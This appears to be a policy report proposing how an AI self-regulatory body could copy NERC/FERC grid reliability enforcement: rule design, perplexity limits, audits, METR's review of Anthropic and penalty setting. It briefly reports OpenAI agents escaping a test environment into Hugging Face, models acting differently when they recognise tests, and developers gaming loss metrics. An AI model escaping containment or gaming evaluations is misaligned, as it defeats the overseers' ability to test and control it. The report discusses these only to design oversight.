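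The existing system has again moved quickly under pressure, this time on data centers. Since 2022, NERC has studied many cases in which data centers and similar facilities suddenly disconnected from the grid, which planners had not predicted, according to its *Open Board of Trustees Mid Year Meeting Materials* (2026). FERC ordered mandatory standards in July 2026 (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The drafts passed their final ballot by mid-October but still needed approval from NERC's board and FERC. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the standards would cover computing facilities that use at least 50 megawatts and connect at 100 kilovolts or more.

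If FERC approves the NERC standards, some AI companies may have to follow them before they have to follow any from an AI SRO. The NERC standards would protect the grid from data centers but would not address the risks that AI models pose to the public.

### Rules about procedure and rules about outcomes

A safety standard can require a company to follow a procedure, such as running a test or reporting an incident within a set number of days. It can also require an outcome and leave the steps to the company. CIP-014 is almost entirely procedural. Other rules require outcomes, such as keeping branches a minimum distance from power lines or making sure a plant is capable of running at a certain temperature.

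After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, an AI SRO might start with rules about test environments. A procedural rule could read:

> Before a developer lets a new frontier model run code in a test environment, an SRO-accredited evaluator shall try to reach the internet from inside that environment, using every method on the SRO's current list. The developer shall send the SRO the complete results within 10 days. If a model reaches a computer outside the environment, the developer shall report this to the SRO within 24 hours of discovering it.

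An auditor could check most of this from the evaluator's report, the dates and the network records, and would need to judge only whether the developer had done what the rule required, not whether the model was dangerous. The main weakness is that the developer could comply without being safe. It could run the test, find a way out, report it on time and start work with the model anyway. The SRO's list might also omit the method that a model later found.

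A rule about the outcome would close the first of these gaps:

> A frontier model shall not be able to connect to any computer outside its test environment. The developer breaches this rule if the model makes such a connection in any test, including any of 300 attempts in which an accredited evaluator instructs it to do so.

This rule lets the developer choose its own defenses, and one recorded connection proves a breach. Compliance is harder to prove. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, 300 independent attempts would all fail only about 5 percent of the time, so 300 failures would be good evidence that the success rate was below 1 percent. But a developer may run millions of tasks with one model. A success rate of one in 10,000 would mean about 100 escapes per million attempts, and the evaluator would need about 30,000 failed attempts to rule out that rate with the same confidence.

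The accuracy of those figures also depends on whether the model performs as well in the test as it would elsewhere, and whether the evaluator knows how to bring out its full ability. A model that recognizes a test might behave differently in it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to get better at noticing when someone is testing or training them.

Power plants have had a similar problem. Investigators of the 2021 failures found that 81 percent of freeze-related outages happened at temperatures above the minimum at which the unit was supposed to be able to run. The owners' stated limits didn't describe how their plants behaved in a storm. With a power plant, at least, engineers can discover the error on the next cold night, measure the temperature, and repair the pipe that froze.

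Containment is one of the easier subjects for an outcome rule in AI, because connections leave traces in network records. A rule against models that can help a novice make a biological weapon would be much harder to enforce. Evaluators can't safely test the real outcome, so they would have to use substitutes such as written questions or harmless laboratory tasks, and experts could disagree about how well these represented the danger. In practice the rule would become a requirement to score below a set limit on a particular test.

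An AI SRO would therefore do better to start with required procedures for most dangers and to use outcome rules where a breach leaves clear evidence, such as an escape from a test environment or the theft of model weights. It should also trial new tests before making them binding. NERC allows field tests of draft requirements, though most of its projects don't include one. Trials would be more useful for AI because its tests are much less settled than methods for measuring a power line.

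### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A limit on perplexity might apply to every developer.

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a text is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss is also known as log-perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 2, or a loss of about 0.69 using natural logarithms, is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens.

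Developers measure perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts text, after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns from a very large amount of text. Pachocki argues that new and surprising abilities come mainly from progress at this stage, and he expects more of them at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's own measure. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, quotes his proposal for "common limits", under which developers would promise not to cross a limit based on perplexity and other measurements until they had reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

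This has advantages as a basis for a rule because the limit would be a number and would apply while a company was building a model rather than when it released it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, connected the idea to the promise in the White House accord to develop common standards. An SRO that adopted the limit would still have to decide how to measure the number.

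Companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its model's average loss is 0.90. If the other uses 1,300 shorter tokens, its model's average is 0.69, and the model appears to have reached the range that Pachocki worries about. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit.

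This problem seems solvable. An SRO could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens and test every model on the same secret text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) think a third party could prepare such a dataset fairly easily.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks such as programming and receives rewards for good results. He compared four OpenAI models by their loss and by their score on Anthropic's version of a general index of AI capabilities. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic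 Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz similarly observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's graph, although almost three years separate them. A low loss is evidence that a model is capable, but a high loss doesn't reliably show that a model is incapable.

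Kaplan's second objection is that the number is easy to game. A developer could change its training so that the measured loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable, with almost no downside. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable but have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z. An auditor would notice that trick, but to find subtler ones, auditors would have to read the training code, examine the data and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether it had hidden abilities. It might sometimes be unclear whether a company had cheated or just adopted a new training method.

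His third objection is that limiting only pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models behave in ways their developers did not intend. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A rule that restricts only what is easy to measure can therefore increase a danger.

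These objections are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but Pachocki did not propose doing that. Kaplan would also measure the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would have outside auditors work inside the companies to check the figures. Larsen and colleagues share several of his concerns but still think a perplexity limit would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They note that Pachocki does not name one. An SRO with access to training code and data could be that third party.

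The threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53 has a similar weakness. Computing power is easier to verify than most properties of a model, but developers are learning to train more capable models with the same amount of it. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. SB 53's duties for each new frontier model would not apply to the models below the threshold.

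### Slow rules for fast-changing models

CIP-014 became enforceable 19 months after FERC's order, and the first winter rules took more than three years from the start of NERC's project. AI models change much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, reports that OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022, or about one every four months. At that rate, OpenAI would train about five models in the time CIP-014 took. With several companies at the frontier, a new model probably appears every month or two.

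A fixed number could become outdated even sooner. Cotra and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate, a developer would go from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks. NERC needed 11 weeks just to write and file CIP-014, even with a strict deadline and shortened comment periods.

The winter standard partly solves this with a formula instead of a fixed temperature. Each owner takes the hourly temperatures at its site for every December, January and February since 2000, and finds the temperature that only 0.2 percent of them fall below, which is about four hours per winter. The owner recalculates this regularly, so the requirement changes with the weather records without a new NERC ballot.

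An AI standard could similarly require developers to pass the SRO's current containment test, and could let its technical staff update the test as they discover new ways for models to escape. The supervising agency would have to approve the update procedure in advance and keep the power to reject any update. Otherwise a private body could change a binding rule without public control, which courts might not accept. Developers would also need notice before a new version applied, except in an emergency.

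For more urgent warnings, NERC uses alerts, which don't need a ballot. Companies must respond to the more serious ones and report what they have done, but they don't have to follow the advice. NERC issued an alert about large new electricity users in September 2025, ten months before FERC ordered standards for data centers. An AI SRO could use alerts to warn every developer within days that a model had found a new way out of a test environment, and to ask each whether its own tests had the same weakness.

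## Finding violations: audits, self-reports and access

NERC and the Regional Entities look for violations under a common set of procedures, the Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program, which FERC approved as part of NERC's Rules of Procedure. The main methods differ in who starts them and how much they rely on the company.

| Method | Who starts it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Regional Entity | A review of how the company has followed selected standards, usually since its last audit |
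| Spot check | Regional Entity | A narrower review, often of one or two standards, at any time |
| Self-certification | Regional Entity | The company states whether it followed particular requirements, sometimes with evidence |
| Self-report | The company | A notice that it may have broken a standard |
| Complaint | Anyone, including employees and neighboring utilities | An allegation that the Regional Entity or NERC looks into |
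| Investigation | Regional Entity or NERC | A detailed inquiry, often after an outage |

Self-certification is cheap, but it is weak evidence of compliance because a company that has overlooked a breach will honestly certify that it complied. Complaints and investigations can uncover breaches that a company has missed or hidden, but investigations often start only after something has gone wrong.

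Companies that run the grid's control rooms face an audit at least every three years. They include reliability coordinators, transmission operators and balancing authorities, which keep generation matched to demand in their areas. Regional Entities audit other companies at intervals based on the risk each one poses. In 2021 NERC called the three-year interval "arbitrary" and proposed dropping it. First and Faugust report that FERC refused because its regulations require rigorous audits.

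### An audit from notice to finding

Before auditing a company that owns transmission lines, a Regional Entity's staff assess how much damage the company could do to the wider grid, given its size, location and equipment. They also consult an annual plan of the risks that deserve most attention. Texas RE's *2026 CMEP IP* describes the 2026 plan as similar to the previous year's. The auditors will probably include the tree standard if the company's lines run through forest, but may spend the time on something else if the lines run through desert.

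The company receives notice about three months before an audit. The notice lists the standards and the monitoring period, which Texas RE's *From the Desk of the CEO* (2026) defines as the time over which the enforcer assesses compliance. The notice also names the auditors and gives their recent employment. Regional Entity staff lead the team, and NERC and FERC staff may join. The company can object to an auditor with a conflict of interest, but it can't choose the team.

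For the tree standard, auditors would ask for a list of covered lines, the annual trimming plan with any changes, and dated inspection records and work orders. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter February 2026* (2026) describes how they send these requests through Align, an online system where a company can acknowledge a request or ask for more time. Sensitive files, such as diagrams of a control center's computer network, go into a separate "secure evidence locker", which lets auditors read them without taking copies.

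A large utility has too many records for auditors to read them all, so they check a sample. If 8 of 400 inspection records are faulty, a random sample of 30 has about a 53 percent chance of missing all 8. If 80 are faulty, the chance of missing them all is about one in a thousand. Sampling therefore usually detects widespread neglect but can easily miss a few isolated failures, even though a single overgrown tree can start a blackout.

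The auditors also interview staff and may visit equipment. If they can't find evidence that the company inspected a line, they record a potential violation and pass it to enforcement staff, who decide whether the company broke the standard and how serious the violation was. Auditors can also recommend improvements where the company has broken no rule.

Three months' notice gives a utility time to trim its trees, so auditors may see the lines in better condition than usual. The notice matters less for old records, because a company can't backdate an inspection report without committing fraud. But auditors can only check old records if the company has to keep them. When FERC refused to drop the fixed audit interval, it was also concerned that NERC wanted to shorten how long companies must keep evidence. An AI developer's logs could be large enough that it would routinely delete them to save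 money, so an AI SRO would have to specify which logs to keep and for how long.

### The backlog and the lighter tracks

In the early years, Regional Entities audited companies with the same functions against the same standards, whatever their size. They also handled minor violations almost as thoroughly as major ones. In 2006, FERC had rejected suggestions that NERC promptly report only the most significant violations, because judging which were less significant was "ultimately subjective".

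Even for a trivial violation with no fine, NERC could send FERC a settlement agreement, a form restating its terms, the original self-report or audit report, a plan for fixing the problem, and proof that the company had carried out the plan. With more than 1,200 violations in 2008 alone, NERC and the Regional Entities soon fell behind. Staff writing up old paperwork violations had less time for new and possibly dangerous ones.

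In October 2009 NERC asked FERC to approve 564 penalties for 140 companies in a single filing. Of these penalties, 541 were for zero dollars and the other 23 totaled $91,000. FERC accepted the filing and suggested that NERC handle minor cases more like parking tickets.

NERC tried several shorter formats before settling on Find, Fix, Track and Report in September 2011. If a company had already corrected a minimal-risk problem, NERC listed the problem in a spreadsheet instead of penalizing the company. FERC accepted the system in 2012 on the condition that NERC set clear criteria, publish the entries, verify the repairs and make the regions apply the system consistently. A year later FERC extended it to some moderate-risk problems, but refused to drop the rule that a senior officer must attest to the repair.

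Cases still moved slowly. The average age of a violation fell only from 11.9 months in 2012 to 11.2 in 2013. FERC said in 2014 that it was hard to tell how much the new system had directly helped reliability.

NERC then reorganized the whole program around risk. It began to fit each audit to the risks each company posed, and added two lighter ways to handle minimal-risk breaches. A "compliance exception" records the breach and its repair without a penalty or a formal enforcement action. "Self-logging" lets a company with good internal controls keep a running list of such breaches instead of filing a separate report on each.

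FERC accepted these changes in 2015 but would not let NERC keep compliance exceptions private. It also required Regional Entities to review a company's internal controls before allowing it to self-log. In 2017 NERC asked again to stop publishing the self-logged breaches, and in 2021 it proposed that FERC check only periodic samples of compliance exceptions. FERC refused both times, saying the second proposal would have removed much of NERC's enforcement from FERC's review.

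FERC and NERC staff also check a sample of the minor cases every year. For the 2024 review, NERC asked the Regional Entities for the evidence behind the cases it picked. The 2025 review found no problems, according to RTO Insider's *FERC, NERC Praise Low-Risk Violation Handling* (2025). That is good evidence that staff apply the lighter tracks properly, but it can't show how many breaches went unrecorded. The backlog has since shrunk, falling by nearly 50 percent in 2025 according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025*.

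An AI SRO would have far fewer companies to watch than NERC does, but each could produce many minor incidents. A model that runs millions of test tasks might try to open a blocked website thousands of times. The SRO could avoid NERC's early backlog if it sorted incidents by risk from the start and let developers log the minor ones. It should still keep a record of every incident, because a series of harmless attempts to escape a test environment may be the best warning of a successful one.

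### What a self-report is evidence of

Companies themselves report most violations NERC records. According to NAES, a power-plant services company, NERC and the Regional Entities treat a high level of self-reporting as a good sign. Auditors see a utility for a few weeks every few years, while its own staff are there every day. If the staff find and report mistakes, the utility probably has working controls and managers who want to hear bad news.

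However, self-reports cover only what a company has found and chosen to disclose. A utility that never checks its work has nothing to report. Another might report dozens of missed deadlines but omit a serious weakness. Self-reporting can also reduce a penalty, which gives companies a reason to disclose violations they expect an auditor to find anyway.

The number of self-reports is hard to interpret. WECC, the Regional Entity for the western grid, reports in its *Oversight Trends Update* (2026) that self-reports under the CIP standards rose by 50 percent in four years. It says several things affect such figures, including stronger internal controls, new versions of standards, and problems shared by related companies. The increase could mean that security got worse, that companies got better at finding lapses, or that they had more rules to follow.

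The same problem arises when comparing standards. RTO Insider reported that five CIP standards accounted for more than 800 violations in 2025, while the most-reported standard on grid operations and planning accounted for 89. CIP rules require utilities to check for new software patches at least every 35 days, for example. A utility with hundreds of devices has many chances to miss a deadline like this, so the high count doesn't prove that utilities neglect security more than maintenance.

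A better test is to compare what companies report with what auditors find on their own. Suppose a company has reported 40 breaches. Auditors who don't know which ones it reported then check a random sample of its records and find ten breaches. If the company had reported eight of them, it is probably disclosing about 80 percent of its breaches, which suggests a total of about 50. If it had reported only two, it is probably disclosing closer to 20 percent, and the total may be about 200. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many marked ones turn up in a later catch.

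An estimate based on ten breaches is rough, and the true total could be higher because some breaches leave no record for either side to find. The sample also has to be random. Audits that concentrate on risky companies and standards use staff well, but their results don't represent the industry, so an SRO would also need some random audits.

A low rate of disclosure could still result from carelessness or concealment. To tell them apart, auditors could search maintenance tickets and emails for breaches that staff knew about and the company did not report. They could also check whether self-reports cluster after an audit is announced and before it starts. After an outage, investigators could check whether the company had already reported the breaches that contributed to it.

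FERC's own staff audit some companies' security every year, which gives FERC an independent source of evidence. Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* summarizes the 2025 results. Most of the companies' protections met the standards, but the auditors found some potential violations and remaining risks. If FERC published how many of these the companies had already reported, outsiders could judge how far to trust self-reports in general.

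### What an auditor would need from an AI developer

SB 53 also relies heavily on companies to disclose their own problems. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, Ziosi (2026) describes an approach in which developers are trusted to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies verify their claims. The report concludes that California needs more capacity for evaluation and assessment, and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also lists how to triage incident reports among the decisions the state must make early.

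To verify a developer's claims, an auditor would need several kinds of records:

- Training records, including the computing power, the data and the tasks used in reinforcement learning. These show whether a model falls under the rules and what behavior the developer rewarded.
- A list of internal deployments, with the date on which staff could first use each model and what it could access. A developer may use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it at all.
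- All test results, including failed and abandoned tests, so that the developer can't show only the favorable ones.
- Incident logs along with the raw network and monitoring data behind them, so that the auditor can look for incidents the developer missed or described too mildly.

An auditor also has to know that the lists are complete, since a random sample can't include tests that the developer left off the list. On the grid, auditors can compare a utility's list of lines with maps and registration records. An AI auditor could compare the list of training runs with the computing power that the developer's data centers used or its cloud providers billed. If the listed runs account for only 80 percent of the total, the developer should have to explain the rest.

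Better records don't help much if nobody can say what would count as a violation. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk about auditing AI companies for this reason. Companies don't make standardized safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on tests of a model's behavior, but training may have taught the model to do well on the tests without making it safer.

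Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports her point. It claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", where misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. An auditor can criticize the reasoning behind this claim but can't check it by measurement, as they can the gap between a branch and a power line.

The same report also covers more ordinary controls, such as monitoring how Anthropic's staff use its models, protecting the model weights and isolating test environments. Auditors could check these much as they check controls on the grid, for example by picking 50 test environments at random and trying to reach the internet from each. An SRO could therefore begin audits now if it limited them to controls. It could publish outside experts' views on the overall risk separately, labeled as judgments.

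### METR at Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic is the closest any outsider has come to publicly auditing a frontier developer. The nonprofit's access grew considerably during 2026.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI speeding up AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

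*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out in October and covers a different part of the August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication, but did neither. An outsider with this access can test whether a company's argument follows from its evidence, but not whether the evidence is accurate or complete.

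Meanwhile, METR had begun a much deeper investigation. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze data.

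*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided: metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures on computing power, test scores for unreleased models, the company's own analyses of the speedup, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore had to rely on Anthropic for the test scores.

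METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Unreleased models were an important part of the evidence. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that capabilities had jumped once and the pace had otherwise not changed. An SRO that audited only released products could make the same mistake.

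Readers of METR's assessment can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR was free to share its main conclusions, disclose that material had been redacted, and say whether its findings depended on that material. Brinsa reports that METR told readers they had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

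Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a rival could learn from the details of how a leading lab speeds up its research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended them on these grounds, though he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But a company could give the same reason for hiding evidence that was merely embarrassing, and the public couldn't tell which it was doing.

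Details of a utility's security weaknesses must also be kept from the public, but FERC can see them, which partly solves this problem for the grid. An AI SRO and its supervisor could likewise receive the full evidence and publish a redacted version. Without such an arrangement, the alternative is to compel disclosure after the fact. Mowshowitz, for example, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

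METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI had sped up its research. In August the company said publicly that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its private report, the company put its central estimate of the speedup just below twofold and called a higher figure plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

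According to Brinsa, METR suggested that calling the speedup roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

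The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so a check for false statements would not have caught it. But "not yet by a factor of 2" gave readers no idea how close to that factor the company thought it was. A reporting standard could prevent this by requiring developers to publish their best estimate and its range, and by letting auditors compare the published estimate with the internal one.

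### Who would do the work

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It was also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in frontier models and should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it.

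These organizations have different weaknesses as auditors. METR took no payment for its assessment, but it needs an invitation, and a company that disliked its conclusions could decline to invite it back. Accenture has the staff for large audits but also helps businesses adopt Claude, which gives it an interest in Anthropic's success. Hugging Face has good reason to take escaped agents seriously after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, but it distributes open models that compete with Anthropic's.

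The workload looks manageable. METR's assessment took roughly 27 person-weeks. Repeating it annually at all six companies that signed the White House accord would take about 165, or fewer than four full-time people. The assessment covers only one question, and audits of security, test environments and biological risks would each need their own specialists. An SRO might need dozens of auditors, which is few compared with the companies' own staff.

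Qualified people may be harder to find than money, because frontier AI developers also want to hire them. Among the contributors to the Carnegie report, one writer has since joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer works for the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53.

Accreditation, one of the tasks planned for SAFA, could set minimum requirements for auditors' skills and rule out obvious conflicts of interest, but it would not stop developers from seeking out a lenient auditor among the accredited firms. A utility can't do this because the Regional Entity for its area audits it. An AI SRO could similarly assign auditors to developers, pay them from a common fund, and rotate them every few years. It could also have a second team repeat a few audits each year, much as FERC and NERC recheck a sample of minor cases.

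An assigned auditor also needs a right to see the evidence. FERC's regulations require companies on the grid to give NERC and the Regional Entities the information they need for their work. METR had no such right at Anthropic. SAFA could create one by making access a contractual condition of membership, but a developer with something to hide could leave. The contract would also need a rule for when a developer refuses a request. A sensible rule would let the auditor take the dispute to a neutral person within a few days and make any refusal public.

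## Penalties: how they are set and whether they deter

NERC and the Regional Entities calculate penalties with the Sanction Guidelines, an appendix to NERC's Rules of Procedure. They begin with two ratings. Each requirement has a violation risk factor, which rates how much a breach could endanger the grid. The violation severity level rates how far the company fell short. If one utility skips 2 percent of its annual tree trimming and another skips 20 percent, the risk factor is the same, but the second breach is more severe.

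Together the ratings give a range of dollar amounts for each day of the violation. NERC's original table had a maximum of $1 million, which NERC has since raised for inflation:

| Risk factor | Lower severity | Moderate severity | High severity | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | $1,000–3,000 | $2,000–7,500 | $3,000–15,000 | $5,000–25,000 |
| Medium | $2,000–30,000 | $4,000–100,000 | $6,000–200,000 | $10,000–335,000 |
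| High | $4,000–125,000 | $8,000–300,000 | $12,000–625,000 | $20,000–1,000,000 |

Enforcement staff choose a base amount within the range, depending on how long the violation lasted and how much harm it did or could have done. They raise it if the company has broken similar rules before, hid the violation, or broke the rule on purpose. They lower it if the company reported its own violation, fixed it quickly, cooperated, or has a good compliance program. Finally, they check whether the company can pay. If the company broke the rule to make or save money, the penalty should at least take away the gain.

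Suppose a utility's own inspector finds a branch inside the minimum distance from an important line, and both the risk factor and the severity are high. The original table gives a range of $12,000 to $625,000. The branch never touched the line, but it was there during a hot week, so staff start at $200,000. They add 25 percent because of a similar violation three years earlier, bringing the penalty to $250,000. They then take off 40 percent because the utility reported the branch and cut it the same day, and another 20 percent of what remains for cooperation and a sound compliance program. The final penalty is $120,000, well above the $30,000 the utility saved by trimming late.

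The guidelines do not set these percentages, and the top of that range is 52 times the bottom. Another enforcer could start at $400,000, apply the guidelines correctly, and arrive at twice the penalty. The table's main effect is that enforcers explain their choices in the same terms, so NERC and FERC can compare cases.

### From settlement to court

After a Regional Entity proposes a penalty, the company can accept it or contest the violation, the amount or both. The two sides can settle at any point before NERC files the case with FERC. If they don't, the case goes to a hearing, with an appeal inside NERC. Companies rarely go that far, and First and Faugust write that one could count the contested cases on two hands. Of 1,025 public violations that NERC filed in spreadsheet form between 2011 and 2020, only 44 had no settlement agreement.

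FERC at first intended to receive settlements only for information, but in 2008 it decided to review them like any other penalty. Review is a check on leniency, because a company and an enforcer that both want to close a case may agree on too small a penalty. FERC considers how serious the violation was, what risk and harm it caused, whether the penalty is consistent with others, and whether it will improve compliance. FERC then usually announces that it will not review the case further. By May 2025 it had reexamined the full record of a penalty only once, when it upheld a $52,000 fine.

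A party that loses at FERC can ask for a rehearing and then go to a federal appeals court, as the Southwestern Power Administration did when it claimed immunity.

In the largest blackout cases, FERC's enforcement staff instead investigated jointly with NERC, and FERC's commissioners voted on the settlements. When a company refuses to settle a case that FERC itself brings, the government needs a new jury trial in federal court before it can enforce the penalty. A court upheld that arrangement in November 2025 in a case about electricity markets, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Enforcement*.

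The legal maximum is now $1,584,648 per violation per day, as eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* shows. FERC set that figure in January 2025. Agencies normally raise such limits every year, but the 2025 levels stayed in place because the government lacked the October 2025 price data needed to calculate the increase, according to another commission's notice in the Federal Register (2026).

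### Florida, 2008

FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2009) describes how an engineer from Florida Power and Light (FPL) went to a Miami substation on 26 February 2008 to test a switch that had malfunctioned. He turned off two levels of protection but told the dispatcher about only one, and the dispatcher didn't understand that any protection was off. The equipment ran without either level for about 37 minutes. A faulty gauge made the switch look sound.

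When the dispatcher opened the switch at the engineer's request, it failed and caused a short circuit. With the local protection off, more distant equipment took about 1.7 seconds to clear the fault. By then the disturbance had spread across the lower two-thirds of Florida. Twenty-two transmission lines shut down, and about 950,000 customer accounts lost power, most of them for less than an hour.

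FPL agreed to a penalty of $25 million. It paid $10 million to the US Treasury and $10 million to NERC, and could spend the other $5 million on grid improvements that no standard required. It could not recover the money from customers. NERC uses penalty money to reduce the fees it collects the following year, so a large fine doesn't enlarge its budget.

The settlement also required FPL to hire two more engineers to analyze grid conditions, train its control-room staff in the effects of switching off protection, and factor reliability into employees' pay. Its compliance managers had to report to executives outside the units that ran the grid. FERC staff and FPL were to choose an outside auditor together, who would check a year later whether FPL had done what it agreed to do.

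FPL did not admit breaking any standard, and the order listed only seven broad groups of standards that FERC and NERC staff accused the utility of violating. Commissioner Marc Spitzer supported the settlement but objected that other utilities could not tell from it which requirements FPL had allegedly broken or how. Commissioner Philip Moeller agreed. This matters for deterrence because a utility that wants to avoid a similar fine needs to know which practices to change. An AI SRO should publish the rule at issue and the facts of the case even when it settles.

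### The Southwest, 2011

On the hot afternoon of 8 September 2011, a major power line in Arizona failed. The grid should have withstood the loss of one line, but the power moved to smaller lines, which overloaded. Within 11 minutes, 2.7 million customers in Arizona, California and Mexico had lost electricity.

The Imperial Irrigation District, a public utility in southeastern California, paid the second-largest penalty. About 44 minutes before the Arizona line failed, the district's software calculated that if one of two transformers in the Coachella Valley failed, the other would overload and shut down. The operator had looked at the software at the start of his shift but was not watching it, and it had no audible alarm. After the Arizona line failed, both transformers shut down in less than a minute.

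FERC and NERC staff found that the district had violated ten requirements, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2014). It had broken some of the same standards before, which counted against it, but it received credit for cooperating, avoiding a hearing and having an effective compliance program. The last credit is hard to reconcile with repeated violations and a plan for the day that relied on old studies. An AI SRO that gives credit for a compliance program should check whether the program catches problems, since every large developer will be able to produce a well-written one.

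WECC, which was both the region's enforcer and the coordinator monitoring the western grid, agreed to pay the most. FERC (2015) lists nine requirements that WECC violated and reports that WECC failed to identify and prevent breaches of the grid's operating limits. The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of that state's grid, settled for $6 million (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC, NERC and CAISO Settle 2011 Southwest Blackout Claims*, 2014).

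| Organization | Penalty | Paid in cash | Invested in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida Power and Light (2008 blackout) | $25 million | $20 million | $5 million |
| WECC (2011) | $16 million | $3 million | $13 million |
| Imperial Irrigation District (2011) | $12 million | $3 million | $9 million |
| California Independent System Operator (2011) | $6 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| Arizona Public Service and Southern California Edison (2011), together | Over $3.25 million | Over $2 million | The rest |

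The penalties for the 2011 blackout totaled more than $37 million, or about $14 for each customer who lost power. A little over a quarter was cash, and the rest went into improvements such as a large battery, equipment to steady the voltage, and more staff for the coordinator.

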